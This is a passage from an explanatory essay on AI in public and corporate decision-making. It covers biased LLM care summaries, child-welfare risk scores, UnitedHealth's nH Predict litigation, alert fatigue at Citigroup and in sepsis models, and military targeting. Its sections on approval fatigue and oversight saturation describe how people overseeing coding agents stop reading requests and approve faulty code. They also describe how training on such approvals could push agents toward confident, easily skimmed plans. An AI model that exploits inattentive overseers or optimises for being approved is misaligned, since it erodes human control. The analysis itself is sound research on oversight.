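Rickman looked for such a pattern in summaries by large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text. The source material was short descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers at a London council between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded descriptions that would not make sense after the change, such as those about a mastectomy, and kept 617 matched pairs.

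Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024. The other two, Meta's BART and Google's T5, dated from 2019 and served as a baseline.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, the two older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and words about mental health 3,623 times for men and 3,351 times for women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. Summaries about women more often began by describing the document ("The text describes...") instead of the person.

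In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For the woman with identical notes, it mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men. Across 54 medical terms and about 1.6 million opportunities for error, the four models together invented a diagnosis only 18 times. The gap in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from leaving out women's problems. A social worker who read "health complications" would have had no reason to suspect that the summary had left out delirium. Nor could anyone reading one summary at a time notice a difference of about 5% in health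 words.

The study did not follow any real care decisions. Rickman thinks a face-to-face assessment would correct some of the first impression, but probably not all of it. The notes were also no longer than 500 words, and newer models may behave differently. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* attributes the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 to one model's training choices rather than to an unavoidable feature of the technology. If that is right, whoever chose the model for a council, probably without reading any case files, would have influenced how its social workers saw thousands of women.

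### Hotline workers who could check the records

People can sometimes make up for a bad output if they can still see the original records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a statistical model that turned its data about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The workers saw the score without an explanation. If the model put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

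A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with what the workers had done.

The workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

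The workers clearly relied on more than the score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the correct data was still available. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The researchers also suggest that a fuller display might have made things worse. If the screen had listed the data behind each score, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. An AI summary carries the same risk because it gives the reader more than a bare score, and so less reason to look further.

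This evidence is limited because most of the errors were small, and the "correct" score was only what the model would have produced from the right data, which may not reflect the child's actual situation. Workers also investigated more than half of the families the system had flagged by mistake.

### A target within 1% of a prediction

A supervisor in Allegheny County had to approve some disagreements with the score. At naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, managers reportedly measured staff by how closely they kept to a prediction. UnitedHealth Group, which owns one of the largest American health insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates, among other things, how many days a patient will stay in a nursing home. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to the insurance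 critic Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

The health news site STAT obtained internal documents about how managers used these estimates. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. STAT's own account, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target.

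For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average, one patient could leave five days early and another five days late, and a manager who looked only at the average would see perfect agreement. Either way, the figure measures how closely staff followed the prediction, and a supervisor can't tell from it whether anyone was well enough to go home. It can also make the tool look better than it is, because staff who shorten stays to match the predictions make those predictions come true.

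*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth has called the tool merely "a guide". A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*).

UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in court. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed staff) use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge. They can approve further care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 doctors decides "without relying on nH Predict".

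One patient's records fit poorly with this account. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, found that a naviHealth doctor had cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that the patient, named Walter, no longer met the criteria for coverage. Her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying two days later. One case cannot establish how naviHealth's doctors usually decided.

By the company's own account, the tool helps families plan, and coordinators also use it when they set the date for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, although they make the final decision on the date. The prediction can therefore influence when someone first considers whether to stop paying, even if the doctor who refuses further payment never sees it. A patient who read the doctor's reasons would not learn about that influence.

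### More than four years to a trial

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors.

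The complaint became known for its claim that the algorithm has a "90% error rate". The figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were overturned, but by the same account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won. Those 20 probably had stronger cases than most, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all denials. No forum reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so nobody can infer that they were right either.

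In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, so the patients could try to prove that UnitedHealth had broken a promise, made in its insurance documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The two sides then argued for months about which documents the patients could see. UnitedHealth called the requests a "fishing expedition" that had little to do with a narrow contract dispute, although it had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026.

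Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins settled much of this argument on 9 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also hand over the care coordinators' performance records and its AI Review Board's papers about the tool. Because thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, Elkins asked for the names of those involved in the cases of 300 patients.

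The judge did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. So the patients can learn what UnitedHealth wanted from the tool and how staff used it, but they may never learn why it gave a patient a particular number of days.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the patients' account, but the insurer brought in naviHealth's staff and its algorithm at the same time, so the increase alone cannot show which caused it.

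UnitedHealth had until 29 April 2026 to comply, more than 29 months after the lawsuit began. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) then gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and moved the date for trial readiness to about 6 December 2027. By then, four years will have passed since the lawsuit began and more than five since the events at its centre.

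The schedule may slip again. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The patients want part of their premiums back. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they object that they would have to find out what the company told the Medicare agency about nH Predict and what the agency reviewed. Elkins allowed the defence anyway. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September also gives the patients' experts more time and asks both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies any liability. No court has yet decided whether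 nH Predict took the place of doctors.

### Rule debt

UnitedHealth at least has policies, training materials and a review board whose papers a court can order it to produce. An organisation that relies on AI agents may have much less to hand over. Its rules used to be in approval workflows and official manuals, but a member of staff can now give an agent a rule by typing a sentence. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up as an organisation's decision rules move out of managed systems and into informal instructions to agents. These rules have no official owner, version history or test record, and nobody checks them against written policy, even though the organisation is still responsible for the decisions.

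Suppose a team leader at the benefits office tells an AI agent to ask for extra proof of address whenever an applicant has moved twice in a year. The instruction seems sensible, but it delays applications from people in insecure housing, and nobody with authority over policy has approved it. A colleague rewrites the instruction in March. In July, the tribunal asks why an application from February took nine weeks, and nobody can find the version in use at the time.

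Cigna's list of tests left better evidence, because journalists could still read a 2014 presentation by Cigna officials years later. To clear its rule debt, an organisation has to find all its scattered instructions, give each one an owner, keep old versions, test the instructions and reconcile them with official policy.

Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory but do not measure how much rule debt any organisation has. Offices had unwritten rules long before AI, and an instruction to an agent at least exists as text that software could save automatically. The main difference is scale, because one reviewer's private habit affects her own 48 cases a day, while an agent can apply the same habit to all 480 overnight.

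### Logs and explanations in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to secure some of this evidence in advance. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits, so it would probably cover the benefits office's system. Other articles require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

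In the Minnesota case, Lokken broke his leg in spring 2022 and his estate sued in November 2023, so an organisation that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted them long before the lawsuit. Article 12 is also vague about what the logs must contain. It gives their purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A benefits system could log the time of every summary without recording what the summary left out.

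These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit. On that timetable, no benefits office has to keep Article 12 logs yet. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither entitles a refused applicant to a record of her case.

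Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output has a right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision was not fully automated. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

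People in the EU already have a related right under data-protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

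That kind of explanation works well for a score, because a customer who learns that an old address lowered her rating can correct the address. It works less well for an omission. The reviewer who refused the housing claim could explain that the rent on file was too low to qualify. As far as she knew, that explanation would be accurate and complete, but it would leave out page 31. The applicant might spot the mistake from the rent figure, but a woman whose summary omitted her delirium might find nothing in the explanation to correct.

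### Keeping what the reviewer saw

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, draws on judicial review, in which a court examines how a public body reached its decision. It proposes that organisations keep records of the whole process, from commissioning the system through its design and its use in individual decisions to any later investigation. The records should suit the people who will use them, since a tribunal and an engineer need different information.

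This would capture choices that a log of individual decisions misses. For example, a council that picked Gemma over Llama 3 would have to record who made the choice and whether anyone had tested the summaries for differences between men and women. But the organisation still decides much of what goes into the record, and it has a reason to leave out whatever might embarrass it later. It can also give a forum more documents than the forum can review.

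For individual cases, the most useful addition would be a copy of what the reviewer had in front of her. In the housing case, the office would keep the 40 pages as they stood that day, the summary, and the model version and instructions used to produce it. It would also list any documents the system had filtered out and record the case's position in the queue and the option preselected on the form. A tribunal clerk could then compare the summary with the file and find the missing letter in minutes.

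In the Allegheny study, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the effects of the fault afterwards, so they could study the wrong scores only because a record remained of what the workers had seen. If the county had kept only the correct data and the final decisions, the workers' overrides would have looked like unexplained disagreements with the model.

Such records have drawbacks. They create more copies of sensitive personal data, and they let managers see how long each reviewer spends on every page. They also show only what was on the screen, which doesn't prove that the reviewer read it. She may have had the landlord's letter open for five minutes while answering the phone.

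### Whether software leaves a better record than a mind

These demands may seem to hold software to an unfair standard, because human decision-makers often leave worse records. A reviewer who works from paper does not record which pages she skipped, and she may write tidy reasons for a decision she made on instinct. If she takes women's illnesses less seriously than men's, she may not know it.

Software also allows a kind of test that is hard to run on people. Rickman could give a model the same person's notes twice, once describing the person as a man and once as a woman, and repeat this for hundreds of people. A social worker who received the same file twice would probably recognise it. The council could run the test before it bought the system and again after every update. Replacing some human judgment with software could therefore make an institution easier to hold to account.

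Rickman notes that the models' output varies at random, so running the same notes again does not reproduce the same summary. The office therefore needs to have saved the original summary. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, nobody can test that version again. A saved summary can show that the model omitted the delirium, but not why.

The organisation also usually holds the record, while the person who needs it is outside the organisation. Anyone with both the file and the summary could easily find the landlord's letter, but the applicant has only the file and may not know that a summary exists. UnitedHealth's patients knew about nH Predict from press reports and had lawyers to pursue the documents, but it still took them more than two years to get an order for records of how the company had designed and used the system.

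## Attention and what people are led to examine

If the benefits office dropped its summaries and showed all 40 pages of every file, every reviewer would have access to the landlord's letter on page 31, but many would never read that far. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

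Simon concluded that a computer eases the demand on an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. A system that reads 1,000 files and gives reviewers 20 would meet this test, but one that leaves them all 1,000 and adds an alert to each would not, however well designed the alerts were.

Directing a reviewer's attention is a different problem from limiting what she can see. If a summary leaves out the letter, she can't find it however careful she is, and that can excuse her for missing it. She often loses this excuse when the letter is in the file but the system directs her elsewhere, because the office can prove that it gave her everything. A tribunal may then ask why she didn't find the letter.

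Ranking can keep a reviewer from ever reaching the cases at the bottom of a list, and three other common software features also steer her attention. Alerts distract her even when they are false. Defaults take effect unless she changes them, so when a form opens with "refuse" already selected, she has to make an extra effort only if she wants to grant the claim. Requests for approval stop the work until she says yes, and if nearly all of them should be approved, she may stop reading them.

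### Twenty errors in a thousand cases

Suppose the office runs a checking system over 1,000 draft decisions, 20 of which contain a serious error. The system flags 16 of those 20 (80%) and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound decisions (10%). The reviewers get 114 flags, of which 16 (14%) are correct. The other 4 errors are among the 886 unflagged decisions.

Checking the flagged decisions takes 19 hours at ten minutes per file, while checking all 1,000 would take 167. But a reviewer who works through the flags finds nothing wrong in six files out of seven, and after a morning she may start dismissing flags at a glance. If she and her colleagues examine half of the flagged files properly and dismiss the rest, they will find about 8 errors, assuming they recognise every error in the files they examine. They will miss another 12, 8 in files they dismissed and 4 in files the system never flagged.

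For each of the 8 flagged errors, the office's log contains a warning, the reviewer's name and her click. She will look careless in hindsight, although someone who dismissed every flag unread would have been right 86% of the time. The log shows no click for the 4 unflagged errors because nobody opened those files.

It is hard to hold a reviewer responsible for files that the office told her she could skip. It makes more sense to hold responsible whoever chose the threshold, the score above which a file gets a flag. That person could have known that the system would miss about 4 errors, though not which ones. To find this out, the office has to open some unflagged files too. If it opens only flagged files, it can calculate that 14% of its flags are right, but it cannot learn that the system misses a fifth of the errors.

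### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business overrode hundreds of warnings with one click. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The systems involved were ordinary automation, not AI.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. This created a $444 billion order to sell 349 stocks.

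The trader then checked the value in only one field. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index's last price, $7,684.40. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The trader then saw a pop-up listing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and reading the rest meant scrolling through another 39 screens. The trader overrode all the "soft" warnings at once, which the software allowed without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 lines were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override. These required no decision, but the software mixed them in with the 646 warnings that did. The warning about the basket's total value might have been the most useful, but it showed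 no figure because of the missing price data.

The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The length of the warning list cannot explain that click, because this box showed only one number, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings may treat one more box as a formality.

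Over the next 14 minutes, Citigroup's trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The trader noticed a strange figure in a separate risk system, found the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup also had people whose job was to watch for such orders. Its system sent 284 alerts about large orders to a desk that was covering for colleagues on leave. The staff there were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with their own firm. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

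Better ranking of alerts might have helped. The PRA describes an earlier incident, in 2018, when Citigroup's monitoring tool did not sort alerts by size or urgency and staff dealt with them one after another. They saw an important alert only after an auction had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup's own review recommended putting the largest orders first.

The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million and treated the pop-up as one of the firm's failings, although Citigroup could have pointed out that its trader had received 711 warnings. The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed" and said the main missing control was a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the firm added one in London, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident.

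The firm had also neglected the threshold for a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, which was reasonable because the pandemic had made markets volatile, but nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident.

### Sepsis alerts, in 2021 and now

A hard limit works for a $444 billion order because nobody would want to place one. Hospital alerts are harder to replace with a hard limit, because someone has to decide whether the patient is really ill. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a statistical model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

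Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this first version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. The model produced alerts for 18% of the patients yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's institute for heart and lung research. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis at 12%. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

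Those flags were about as reliable as the benefits office's, but the model missed two-thirds of the cases, compared with a fifth at the benefits office. Doctors could still catch cases the model missed, because they were also watching their patients. But staff could wrongly take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

Epic had reported much better results, largely because it defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Such alerts can count as successes in a test, but they point to patients who already have a doctor's attention. Results at other hospitals ranged from worse than chance to strong, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation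 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

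The alerts are still a burden. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold could therefore miss many more patients, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts, without anyone choosing that outcome. In August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives.

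### Approval fatigue and saturated overseers

AI agents add requests for permission to the alerts that people already receive. A coding agent, for example, may ask for approval before running a command, installing software or opening a file. Most of these actions are harmless, and a user who has approved 50 requests in a row may not read the 51st. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

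Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent has an unusually hard job. She wants the agent to finish her work, but she must also judge whether each step is safe, which means following its plan, its tools and its earlier actions. The agent produces this material faster than she can read it. If it works well for long periods, she has less reason to pay attention and less practice at the task, so she is least prepared when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in work on industrial control rooms.

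They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. If training treats those approvals as evidence of good work, later systems will produce more such plans, and users will find them even easier to approve unread. The paper bases its argument on other people's research and includes no experiment that traces the whole loop.

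*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have adapted sensibly, no longer answering routine requests so that they could watch for signs of trouble. They could also have noticed problems later and had more to interrupt, so the data don't show whether their oversight was better.

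Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will get used to agents as they got used to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and authorising them requires keeping track of a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Like the benefits reviewers, even a perfectly alert person can review only so many requests. If each request takes two minutes to judge, three agents that each send ten an hour take up all her time, and she can examine a fourth agent's requests only by neglecting the others. This problem is called oversight saturation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among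 the ways in which groups of agents can fail. Rest may cure fatigue, but relieving saturation requires fewer requests or more people.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on where people's checking goes wrong. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a hidden fault but passed the check in two. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it with their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

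Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at the tasks with hidden faults and missed it in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in 5 of those they failed to recognise it. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. A test that cancelled a charge would have missed this mistake, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

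All of the code was on the screen, so this was a failure of attention. People seem to have taken a passed check as a sign that they could stop looking. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." A supervisor who counted prompts, tests and clicks would have concluded that most participants were overseeing the agent well.

An obvious failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds up, reliable agents will be hard to oversee because every success reduces attention to the next task.

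Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the gain.

The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the faults, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. These figures therefore can't predict how often professional programmers miss faults. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude only that leaving final approval to the user is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility. Their participants had time, information and the power to change the code, and most still approved faulty work.

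### Whether overseers lose their skills

Better programmers caught more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So oversight seems to depend on being able to do the job oneself, and it would suffer if using AI weakened that ability.

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on the video. In a 2025 article in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, looking only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the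 system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

The doctors may have got used to looking where the AI pointed and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors might also find fewer growths, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised more than 2,000 times, so a change in habits of attention seems more likely than lost skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

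Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on falling vigilance and critical thinking, users' reports that their skills are fading, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Brain activity during one task does not measure what someone can do later without help. None of this research tracked people over years of supervising AI agents, so long-term skill loss among them is plausible but unproven. Beginners may face a different problem, because they could start supervising work they never learned to do.

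### Remedies for scarce attention

The simplest remedy is to send fewer alerts. Suppose the benefits office raises its threshold, so that the system flags 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the sound decisions. The reviewers now get about 41 flags, of which 12 are right. If they have time to examine 57 files properly, they can get through all 41 and find all 12 errors. At the old threshold, with 114 flags, they would examine half and find about 8. Reviewers therefore find more errors with the less sensitive system, but the head of the office would have to defend a setting that appears worse because it leaves 8 errors unflagged instead of 4.

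Firmer limits can also reduce the number of requests people have to review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which actions an agent may take alone, letting software check whatever needs no judgment, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit, for example, cancels absurdly large orders without asking the trader.

A cap on caseloads prevents saturation directly. For people who oversee agents, it would limit the number of agents one person supervises as well as the number of files she signs. It is uncertain whether the extra time would improve her checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them catch the fault, or they may have taken longer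 because they had found something to fix.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with AI and working without it, to limit fatigue and keep their skills in use. If the AI system is good, a patient whose doctor is working without it that day may get a worse examination. An office can avoid this problem by having staff practise on closed cases where the right answer is already known.

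Deliberate friction makes it harder for people to approve actions without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" People can get into the habit of clicking through these questions, as they can with mandatory pauses, so the questions are best kept for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo.

Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI system's advice is a stronger form of friction, though it only helps with files that someone opens. It can make reviewers resist good advice as well as bad, but it also leaves a record of what they thought before and after seeing the recommendation. A tribunal could use that record to tell whether a reviewer had exercised any independent judgment.

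Managers can test attention by planting known errors among the flags and counting how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer's score falls, managers could give them a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is also a kind of workplace surveillance. Staff who know that a bonus depends on the score may also hunt for planted errors instead of real ones.

The office can learn what the system misses only by checking unflagged cases. If it draws 100 of its 886 unflagged decisions at random, it has a 38% chance of finding at least one of the 4 errors, so the checks do little to protect the applicants in a single batch. Over ten batches, it would check 1,000 unflagged decisions and expect to find four or five errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many the system misses. The checks would take about 17 hours per batch, nearly as long as examining all the flags.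 An office under pressure will be tempted to drop them first, because they usually find no errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. They rely mainly on studies of single remedies, often in other fields, and nobody has shown how well a full set works for people who supervise agents.

### When nobody could read everything

Defenders of triage can object that this criticism compares AI with an ideal that never existed. Many institutions cannot read every file, and some factor always determines which ones they read, such as the order of arrival or how persistently an applicant phones. If the benefits office has only 19 hours for checking, it can examine 114 of its 1,000 decisions. It would find about 2 of the 20 errors if it chose decisions at random, and 16 if it used the flags. Missing the other 4 is a real failure, but without the system the office would have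 missed about 18.

This is a good argument for triage, and the sepsis results support it, since a warning several hours before doctors suspect anything is worth some false alarms. But the argument depends on people examining the flags, which they may stop doing if too many are false. It also doesn't account for which applicants the model misses. Random selection gives every applicant the same chance of a second look, whereas a model's misses can follow a pattern, like the omissions in Gemma's summaries. One group of applicants could therefore go unchecked for years, and the office would not find out unless it sampled the unflagged files.

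The comparison also changes if the institution used to read everything. The office's ten reviewers could examine all 1,000 decisions in about two working days. If their manager buys the checking system and assigns them only the flagged files, she saves 148 hours of work but accepts about four serious errors that they might have caught. That may be a reasonable trade, but it is her decision, and the applicants affected by those errors should be able to ask her about it.

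## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

Armies, like benefits offices, collect more information than their staff can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed around the clock, and analysts never watched some of the footage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses both examples to explain the need for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that AI could look through such material first.

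On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Project Maven's main product, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the same day, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Maven affects how fast officers decide, what they see and where they look, and these effects are hard to separate in the Minab case.

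### From a yellow box to an order

Maven, software from the data company Palantir, handles most of the steps between noticing something and attacking it. It combines data from many sources on one map. Central Command (Centcom), the US command for the Middle East, had connected it to 179 sources by 2024. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one for a person to confirm. When an officer selects a target, the software uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer can then send the order and watch the result on the same screen.

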